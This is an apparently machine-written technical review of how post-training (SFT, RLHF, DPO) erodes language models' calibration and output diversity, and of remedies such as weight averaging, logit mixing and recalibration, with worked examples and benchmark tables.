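# Recovering base-model properties after post-training: weight averaging, diversity-aware training and recalibration

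## What post-training changes and how recovery is measured

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across a very large body of general text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it is awkward to use because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Papers call the post-trained model aligned, instruct or instruction-tuned.

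Post-training also has side effects. A post-trained model tends to be overconfident in its answers and to repeat itself when a user asks the same thing many times, and it does worse than its base model on some tasks. Researchers have tried to recover the lost properties while keeping the assistant behavior by averaging the two models' weights (the network's learned numbers), changing the training, or correcting the model's confidence afterwards.

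### From base model to assistant

A base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. To make it do a task, users usually put a few worked examples before the question and let the model continue the pattern. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes these examples mostly unnecessary. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, then train the model further to raise the probability of each token in those responses. SFT uses the same objective as pre-training, but on a far smaller and narrower set of texts.

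The next step uses comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, and it became the standard account of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for the SFT stage, then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer, so a difference of 1 means a 73% chance.

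In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scores well. The objective has two parts:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the reference, and β sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Protecting diversity was therefore part of the design from early on. But the reference is usually the SFT model, not the base model, so the penalty can't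 protect anything that SFT has already removed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling answers during training. It works on pairs, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected one y_l, and minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In words: training raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, and lowers the rejected answer's. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly count for more. DPO is now the commonest form of preference optimization, the general name for training on such pairs.

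Newer recipes often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer by comparing a mathematical result or running tests on code. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies one such recipe in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every stage. The stages are SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has no KL penalty here. "Post-training" can therefore mean one stage or several, with different data and restraints, and it matters which stage a remedy is meant to undo.

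### The alignment tax

What a model loses in post-training is usually called the alignment tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used the term early on, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, for the worry that aligned models may perform worse than raw ones. They headed their discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because the difference can go either way. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for lower scores on public language benchmarks. In this first sense, the tax is a loss of task accuracy, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines as the score on a general test suite before post-training minus the score after.

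Later papers have broadened the term "alignment tax". Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that looking only at accuracy is too narrow, and count lost calibration and lost diversity as part of the tax. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for answers becoming alike, and connects this to the problem of estimating uncertainty. Some methods estimate how unsure a model is by sampling several answers and measuring how much they disagree, so they can't detect uncertainty when the answers are all the same.

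The wider sense is more useful here, though it makes "the tax" several quantities instead of one. A model can gain accuracy and lose calibration in the same training run, so a remedy needs a separate score for each quantity.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The model can state a confidence figure in words, or researchers can compute one from its output probabilities. He, Cui and colleagues (2023) use output probabilities in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. They label each question's options A, B, C and so on, read off the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token, and take the largest as the model's confidence.

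A base model given only a question may be unlikely to start its reply with a letter. Every letter then gets a low probability because of the format, and this method makes the model look uncertain when it isn't. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fix this, so a comparison of base and post-trained models that omits them can misjudge the base model.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin they take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

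ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of answers in bin m, |B_m| is the number of answers in that bin, and n is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers twenty questions. On ten it is 90% confident and gets five right; on the other ten it is 60% confident and gets six right. The first bin has a gap of 0.40 and half the answers, so it contributes 0.20. The second has no gap, so the ECE is 0.20.

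A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 11 of 20 questions right, or 55%. If it had reported 55% confidence on every question, its ECE would have been 0. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula uses absolute gaps. Checking that requires comparing average confidence with accuracy.

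### Diversity and pass@k

Diversity is harder to measure because researchers first have to decide when two answers count as different. A model can rephrase one idea indefinitely, so most of the measures below compare meanings rather than wording. They start from several answers to the same prompt (Karouzos and colleagues draw sixteen). Researchers use them to detect diversity collapse, also called mode collapse, which is the narrowing of a model's answers to one prompt after post-training.

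One measure is the average distance between the sentence embeddings of two answers, taken over all pairs. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A score near 0 means the answers all have much the same meaning, and a score near 1 means they have little in common.

Another measure is the effective number of distinct answers, which Karouzos and colleagues calculate with a formula called the Vendi Score. It uses the same similarities but ranges from 1, when all answers are identical, to the number of samples, when all are unrelated. If sixteen answers split evenly into two unrelated groups of identical answers, the effective number is 2 and the average distance is 0.53. If fifteen answers are identical and the other is unrelated to them, the effective number drops to about 1.3 and the average distance to about 0.13, although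 there are still two distinct answers.

Coverage, unlike these two measures, accounts for the quality of the answers. Sixteen different nonsense answers would score very well on the other two. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, include prompts with a fixed list of valid answers, such as asking for a country in North America, and measure the share of the list that the samples reach. A model that names only the United States, Canada and Mexico covers 3 of the 23 countries, or 13%. Where no complete list exists, they add up quality scores for the distinct answers and divide by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach.

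Other coverage measures use counts instead of proportions. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) lets each task define what is useful and what is a duplicate. In molecule design, for example, close variants of one structure add little. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports three figures separately: the percentage of outputs that are valid, the percentage of valid outputs that are unique, and the number of distinct valid outputs, called the yield. These figures can rank models differently. If one model gives 80 valid answers in 100 tries, 20 of them distinct, and another gives 40 valid answers, 30 of them distinct, the first is more reliable but the second has the higher yield.

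Some of a base model's variety must be variety in its mistakes, which is not worth recovering. For tasks where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute embedding distance twice, once over all the samples and once over only the correct ones. The second figure is the better target for methods that try to restore variety.

For mathematics and code, many papers instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each independent try has a 10% chance of success, pass@1 is 10% and pass@16 is about 81%. Pass@k also depends on how success is spread across problems. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 50% for every k. A model with a 50% chance on every problem has the same pass@1, but its pass@16 is almost 100%.

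*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) warns against using pass@k as a proxy for diversity, because the score depends only on how much probability falls on correct answers. Sixteen copies of one correct proof score the same as sixteen different correct proofs.

### The three families of remedy

Weight averaging, also called merging or interpolation, builds one new model from two existing ones with the same architecture. In its simplest form every parameter of the new model is a weighted mean of the two old values:

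θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_post

The merge coefficient λ is the share of the post-trained model in the merge, so λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 is the post-trained one. If a parameter is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the post-trained model, then at λ = 0.6 it becomes 0.26. Merging requires no training, and the result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original model. Some papers use a different symbol or measure the share of the base model instead, but all values of λ below follow this convention. In some experiments the earlier model is an SFT model rather than the base model, and λ = 0 then refers to the SFT model. Hu and colleagues mainly use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and some researchers restore only certain layers. All of these methods need the weights of both models,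 so people who can access a model only through a company's interface can't use them.

Diversity-aware training changes the choice of examples or the objective in post-training so that the model loses less diversity during that training. It requires starting weights, the training data and enough computing power to rerun the training.

Recalibration adjusts a model's output probabilities without changing its weights. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's output scores by one fitted number. Recalibration needs only those scores or probabilities and a set of questions with known answers to fit the correction.

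### Recovered share

Studies of these remedies use different models and different tests, so their raw scores don't compare well. A ratio helps. The recovered share is the part of the gap between the post-trained model and the base model that a remedy closes:

recovered share = 100% × (post-trained score − remedied score) / (post-trained score − base score)

Applying the same arithmetic to something that post-training improved, such as instruction following, gives the share of the alignment gain that the remedy removes.

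In a hypothetical example, a base model has an expected calibration error of 0.05 and its post-trained version has 0.45. Averaging the two gives a model with an error of 0.15, which recovers 0.30 of the 0.40 gap, or 75%. The base model follows 20% of instructions correctly, the post-trained model 80% and the averaged model 71%, so averaging loses 9 of the 60 points gained, or 15%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use, but the two percentages can be compared with those of other remedies. If another remedy recovered more and lost less, the averaged model would not be on the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one measure without losing on another.

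*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the two differences behind these ratios. It calculates the capability lost by subtracting the aligned model's average benchmark score from the reference model's, and defines alignment gain separately. It measures alignment by how often the model gives a preferred answer a higher probability than a rejected one. Other papers use instruction following, human ratings or refusals of harmful requests, and a remedy that only slightly lowers one of these measures may greatly lower another.

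The ratio is also unreliable when the gap is small. If post-training lowers accuracy from 50% to 49% and a remedy raises it to 51%, the recovered share is 200%, even though the two-point change could easily be noise. Raw scores are a better guide for accuracy, where base and post-trained models are often close. Recovered share is more informative for calibration and diversity, where the gaps tend to be wide.

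## Measurements of released models: what is lost and at which stage

Several developers publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so researchers can run the same tests on both. These comparisons show how much released models have lost. They are weaker evidence about what caused the losses, because anything the developer did between the two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could have contributed.

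### Calibration before and after post-training

Hu and colleagues ran eight pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. They put five worked examples in each prompt, so the format should put the base models at little disadvantage. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Base accuracy | Post-trained accuracy | Base ECE | Post-trained ECE |
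|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Calibration got worse in all eight model pairs, while accuracy rose in four and fell in four. Gemma-3-27B lost 1.6 points of accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.48. Hu and colleagues describe the rise in ECE as an order of magnitude. That fits the Gemma models well, but Llama-3.1-8B's ECE only tripled. How much calibration worsens seems to depend a good deal on the developer's post-training recipe.

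Nearly all of the change after post-training is in confidence, the probability a model gives its chosen answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the mean confidence of the three larger Gemma models rose from about 40% to over 90%. Accuracy hardly changed. Gemma-3-12B, for example, went from 34.7% to 33.6%.

Calibration can worsen even when accuracy improves. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, post-training raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 54% to 63%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.33. The same post-training raised the model's score from 19% to 77% on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, and from 16% to 56% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. For this model, the alignment tax is mostly a loss of calibration. Its accuracy losses are a few points at most, far smaller than its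 gains on other tasks.

These figures come from the probabilities of multiple-choice options, but assistants usually answer in sentences. To measure confidence on open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, had another model reduce each one to a short answer, and took the share of the most common short answer as the confidence. If seven of ten replies amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They tested models from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, asking for a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning.

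Only the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Post-trained models were not, however they answered, which agrees with the multiple-choice results. But base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step. Anyone who compares a base model that answers directly with an assistant that reasons first would therefore blame post-training for a loss of calibration that reasoning causes by itself.

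The chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's text from the assistant's, also worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131. Adding the template raised ECE by another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase. The average loss of calibration is much smaller than in the table above, but the models and tests differ.

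It is less clear which stage causes the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) attributes it to supervised fine-tuning, and shows released models becoming overconfident on MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro, whichever instruction dataset their developers used. Both could be right. Hu and colleagues compared only the first and last checkpoints, so their table can't show which stage is responsible.

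The problem persists with newer training methods, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, an overview from September 2026. The overview attributes this to incentives, since most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that always guesses therefore scores at least as well as one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Developers who train for these scores and never measure calibration have little reason to notice its loss.

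### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

The stages are much better documented for diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks covering summarization, code, mathematics and other reasoning, instruction following, stories, and questions on which people's values differ. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and removed any written reasoning before measuring diversity.

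The checkpoints belong to three lines of models, all trained from one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data is about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data comes from a wider range of sources. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning.

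The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity (the average embedding distance), averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of distinct answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished assistants. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, even though a judge model chose the assistants' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, both assistants had only 22% of the base model's diversity.

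The loss of diversity in meaning is easy to miss because the wording doesn't narrow in the same way. In the Think line's stories, a score for varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data determines the stage at which diversity collapses. The Think line learns from two teachers whose answers vary little, so it loses most of its diversity at SFT. The Instruct line learns from more sources, keeps more diversity at SFT, and then loses it at DPO. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it because nobody varied the data and the training method independently. DPO may look harmless in the Think line only because SFT had already removed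 most of the diversity.

Instruct-SFT's developers trained it from Think-SFT, not from the base model. Think-SFT had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. In training order, diversity fell from 100% to 38%, rose to 62%, then fell to 39% and 34%. The "−38" in the table compares Instruct-SFT with the base model, and Instruct's own SFT data did not cause that loss. That second round of SFT regained 24 points, or about 39% of the diversity that Think-SFT had lost.

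Further training on broader data reversed part of the collapse, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair a finished model. But the variety may have come from the new data rather than from the base model, and one can't tell which from the distances between embeddings.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the diversity, but this is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because they learned little from post-training and there was little change that could have narrowed their output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 50–61% at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories were about as good as the base model's.

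All of these results come from one model family at one size, and the reinforcement learning stage may do more damage in other models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) examines Tülu 3.1, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B with the same three stages. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model beat its DPO predecessor on competition mathematics when each had 16 tries per problem, but lost when each had 256. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model produce common solutions more reliably and rare ones less often, including some that were the only way to reach a correct answer.

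Sixteen samples would not have revealed that loss. The small gain in the Think line is compatible with the Tülu result because the two studies measured different things. In the Instruct line, too, reinforcement learning had a large effect on some tasks, which is not visible in the average of −5. On GSM8K, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

### How much of the lost variety was error

Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of diversity across all answers with the loss across only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. Any loss that remains among the correct answers is real, and the rest comes from removing errors.

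The paper estimates that the real share of the loss is 83% on IFEval, 57–64% on the mathematics sets, and, on the programming sets, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is probably too low. In the appendix averages, the distance among all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model, and the distance among correct answers fell from 0.196 to 0.064. This means about 65% of the loss persisted among correct answers, and the same calculation for Instruct gives 62%. A measure that compares the structure of correct programs also shows clear narrowing on MBPP, from 0.93 to 0.59 in Think.

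One difficulty is that a prompt counts towards the second figure only if at least two of the 16 answers are correct. Only about a fifth of the base model's MBPP attempts were correct, so many of its prompts drop out, and those that remain are presumably easier. The exact percentages are less reliable than the ordering, with IFEval at the top and HumanEval at the bottom.

The HumanEval results show why full recovery of diversity would be a bad target. From the base model to the final Instruct model, the distance between programs fell from 0.411 to 0.093 among all programs, but only from 0.123 to 0.091 among correct ones. A remedy that restored the full 0.411 would mostly bring back programs that fail. No automatic test can distinguish good answers from bad for stories and contested questions, so the share of diversity recovered on those tasks needs a separate measure of quality.

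Real narrowing matters in practice because many methods depend on samples that differ. One is majority voting, in which the model answers a question 16 times and the most common answer is used. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. However, the Think model's single answer was right 93% of the time, so a user who wants one correct answer is better off with the Think model. The loss of variety matters more to someone who wants several different proofs or a set of ideas to choose from.

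### Larger models

The best evidence on model size comes from *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), which compared released pairs of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and of Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled every story on eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name, and the researchers measured how widely the labels were spread.

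Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones, so the gap between base and post-trained models grew with size in both families. The test used a single kind of prompt and did not filter for quality. Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are poor or off topic, so some of the gap is not worth closing. But larger base models should produce fewer bad stories, so poor quality is unlikely to explain why the gap grows with size.

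Calibration does not follow the same pattern. In the Gemma models, ECE after post-training falls from 0.66 at 1 billion parameters to 0.48 at 27 billion, while in Qwen2.5 it is higher at 3 and 7 billion than at 1.5 billion. Outsiders can't easily check whether either trend continues in the strongest current assistants, because their developers don't release the base models.

### Can changes at inference bring the variety back?

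If the narrowing came from how an assistant answers, users could undo it without changing the weights. Karouzos and colleagues tested one version of this idea by starting each Think model's reply with an empty reasoning block, to make the model answer immediately.

The paper reports that suppressing the final Think model's written reasoning restored diversity in no case, but its figures show that diversity rose on the three summarization tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This gain was not useful because the summaries were bad. A judge model preferred them to human-written references 12.5% of the time, against 38.2% with reasoning and 26.0% for the base model. On the other 12 tasks, the Think model's average distance was 0.118 both with and without written reasoning. Accuracy also fell on other tasks, by 18 points on GSM8K.

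Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the weights and "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Yun, An and colleagues give this some support in *The Price of Format*, where they found that answers stay similar even when a high sampling temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. They also found that the chat template contributes to the narrowing.

The conclusion is still too broad, because a different prompt can do quite a lot. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked models to write five answers to a request, each with a probability, instead of one answer. In creative writing this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary prompt, and more capable models gained more. It brought diversity to 66.8% of the base model's level. (The recovered share must be somewhat lower, since an ordinary prompt doesn't start from zero.)

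An example from Zhang and colleagues suggests that much of the base model's knowledge survives post-training. When asked directly to name a US state, a model kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas. But when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pre-training text. Springer and colleagues also tried asking for several different stories in one prompt. This narrowed the gap to the base model but did not close it, and the gap was still wider for larger models.

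Prompting can recover part of the loss, and none of the evidence rules out recovering more by editing the weights. Karouzos and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed how the model produced its answers, so they did not test methods such as averaging, which change the weights. If the collapse is in the weights, that is a reason to try changing them. The rise from 38% to 62% in the Instruct line shows that more training can partly reverse the collapse, and the averaged models of Hu and colleagues regained some calibration and diversity without further training.

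## Theory: why training narrows a model and why averaging can help

Part of the narrowing in released models follows from the objective that developers use for preference optimization and reinforcement learning. This objective has an exact solution, which at common settings puts almost all its probability on one kind of answer. The theory of averaging is less complete. Mixing two models' outputs amounts to training with a stronger KL penalty, but this is only roughly true of mixing their weights, and existing theories only partly explain why weight averaging works.

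### The best model under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the model could learn any probabilities at all. Written out over all possible answers y, the RLHF objective is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof of which π does best. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

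where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π*, the objective becomes

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The ideal model's probability for each answer is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this formula, so it has the same ideal solution.

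Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion. The reference model outputs coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, and the reward model scores tea 0.5 higher, which means about 62% of people prefer tea. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of tea by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises its probability to 52%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^5, or about 148, and the probability of tea rises to 99%. Sixteen answers drawn from that model would all be tea about 85% of the time.

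A β of 0.1 is realistic. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used it for most of their DPO training in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*.

The same arithmetic can produce overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to option A on each of a set of two-option questions, and A is correct on 60% of them. If the reward model scores A 0.5 higher on all of these questions, training at β = 0.1 raises the model's confidence in A to more than 99%, while its accuracy stays at 60%.

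### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024, since published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*) starts from the idea that a model's answers should match the spread of people's preferences. If 62% of people prefer tea, the model should suggest tea 62% of the time. In the extreme failure, which the paper calls "preference collapse", the model almost never gives the answer that a minority prefers.

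With no KL penalty, the best model always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%. The penalty softens this effect but adds its own bias. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds in people's preferences. The trained model's odds therefore match people's preferences only if the reference model was neutral. In the example it was not, so tea got 52% instead of 62%.

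A lopsided reference model makes the bias much worse. Suppose it gives one answer a probability of 99% and the other 1%, and nine people in ten prefer the rare one. Training at β = 1 raises the rare answer to only about 8%. Training at β = 0.1 raises it to almost 100%, so the other answer nearly disappears. A β of about 0.32 would match the 90% preference, but the right value differs from prompt to prompt, and developers normally set one β for all of them.

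Xiao and colleagues show that this bias remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, and also when a different measure of divergence replaces KL. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same biased target. Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

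It is less clear how lopsided reference models are in practice. Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. The reference model often gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since a text's probability shrinks with every token. That weakens the evidence, because one opinion can be worded in countless ways, and a large gap between two texts doesn't show a large gap between two opinions. The formula applies equally to whole groups of answers with the same reward, and the gap between such groups would matter for minority views.

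### Why the penalty protects so little variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make a more general argument. They compare any two answers, a and b, at the optimum:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Small differences in reward become large differences in probability. At β = 0.1, coffee keeps at least 10% of the probability only if tea's lead in reward is under 0.26, which corresponds to people preferring tea by about 56 to 44. GX-Chen and colleagues also mention a β of 0.001, at which a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

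Equal rewards don't restore variety either. With verifiable rewards, every correct answer typically scores 1 and every wrong one 0, so the relative probability of two correct answers stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model finds a common correct solution 30% of the time and a rare one 0.3% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. At β = 0.1, the ideal trained model is almost never wrong, but it gives the common solution 99% of the time and the rare one 1%. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common training settings specify a target with a single peak, so even a perfect optimizer would produce a model with little variety.

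The collapse is built into the objective, but that can't fully explain what happens in reinforcement learning. In the example, the rare solution's probability rose from 0.3% to 1%, and when all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum never makes any of them less likely. Yet Tülu 3.1 apparently lost some rare correct solutions during reinforcement learning. Real training must therefore depart from the ideal somewhere, possibly because the model learns from a limited number of samples, which seldom include the rare solutions.

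Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty helps. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing average reward and holds that the KL penalty only works against it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse. In that proof, if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. These positions are compatible because the proof guarantees only that the probability is above zero. At β = 0.01, coffee keeps a probability of about 3 in 10²², which is too low for any user ever to see it.

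GX-Chen and colleagues show that when a KL penalty is added to a reward, collapse depends more on the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps than on the penalty's direction. Collapse is often attributed to direction because the usual "reverse" form is supposed to favor a single peak, while the "forward" form, which swaps the two distributions, is supposed to cover them all. Direction does change the shape of the target distribution, but the target can have a single peak under either form. Their remedy is to change the rewards rather than the direction of the penalty.

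These arguments don't cover supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has no reward and caused the largest loss in Olmo 3's Think line. When later stages use the SFT model as their reference, the KL penalty helps preserve any narrowing that SFT caused.

### Mixing outputs is like strengthening the penalty

If a small β causes the narrowing, one remedy is to retrain with a larger one. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get nearly the same result without retraining, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) builds on it. Both methods mix the two models' logits, the scores a network gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities.

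The argument takes two steps. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y)/β = log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + log Z

Training with a penalty of β/λ instead of β would multiply the left-hand side by λ. Putting that into the formula for the optimum gives a model proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π*(y)^λ

Logits are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so multiplying powers of probabilities is the same as averaging logits with coefficients 1 − λ and λ. An equal mix (λ = 0.5) therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

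The drink example shows what this could recover. The table starts from the model trained at β = 0.1, and diversity is the chance that two samples differ. The last column gives the share of the gain in average reward that mixing removes.

| λ | Equivalent penalty | Tea | Diversity recovered | Reward gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 97% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 89% | 38% | 17% |
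| 0.25 | 0.40 | 70% | 87% | 49% |
| 0 | infinite | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The trade is favorable here because tea's probability is already close to 100%. Lowering it from 99% to 89% reduces the reward only slightly but makes coffee about eleven times as likely.

The result is exact only for whole answers, and only if training reached the optimum. Language models write one token at a time, and mixing logits at each token ignores how the two models would differ over the rest of the answer. The approximation still seems good, since Liu, Guo and colleagues report that mixed models behave very much like models retrained with the corresponding penalty. But running two models at once doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

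Zhu and colleagues avoided a second full copy of the model by adding one layer to an SFT model and training only that layer with DPO. They then mixed the logits computed with and without the layer, so λ = 0 gives the SFT model. For Qwen2.5-7B, DPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 82.2% to 72.7%, and an equal mix raised it to 77.8%, a recovered share of 53%. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, DPO raised the win rate from 8.3% to 45.1%. The mix lowered it to 30.5%, losing 40% of the gain, which is a worse trade-off than in the drink example. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO raised the GSM8K score from 57.0% to 60.7%, so there was no loss to recover.

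### Averaging weights is a different operation

Weight averaging avoids having to run two networks, but it isn't equivalent to mixing their logits. A network multiplies many of its weights together, directly or indirectly, so its logits don't change in proportion to its weights.

The simplest case is a network whose only logit is the product of two weights. If both weights are 1.0 before training and 1.2 after, the logits are 1.00 and 1.44. An equal mix of the logits is 1.22, and averaging the weights gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. But if training moves both weights to 3.0, the trained logit is 9, so the mixed logit is 5, while the averaged weights give 4. For small changes in the weights, the discrepancy grows roughly with the square of the change. The discrepancy is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and largest near the middle, where many merges lie.

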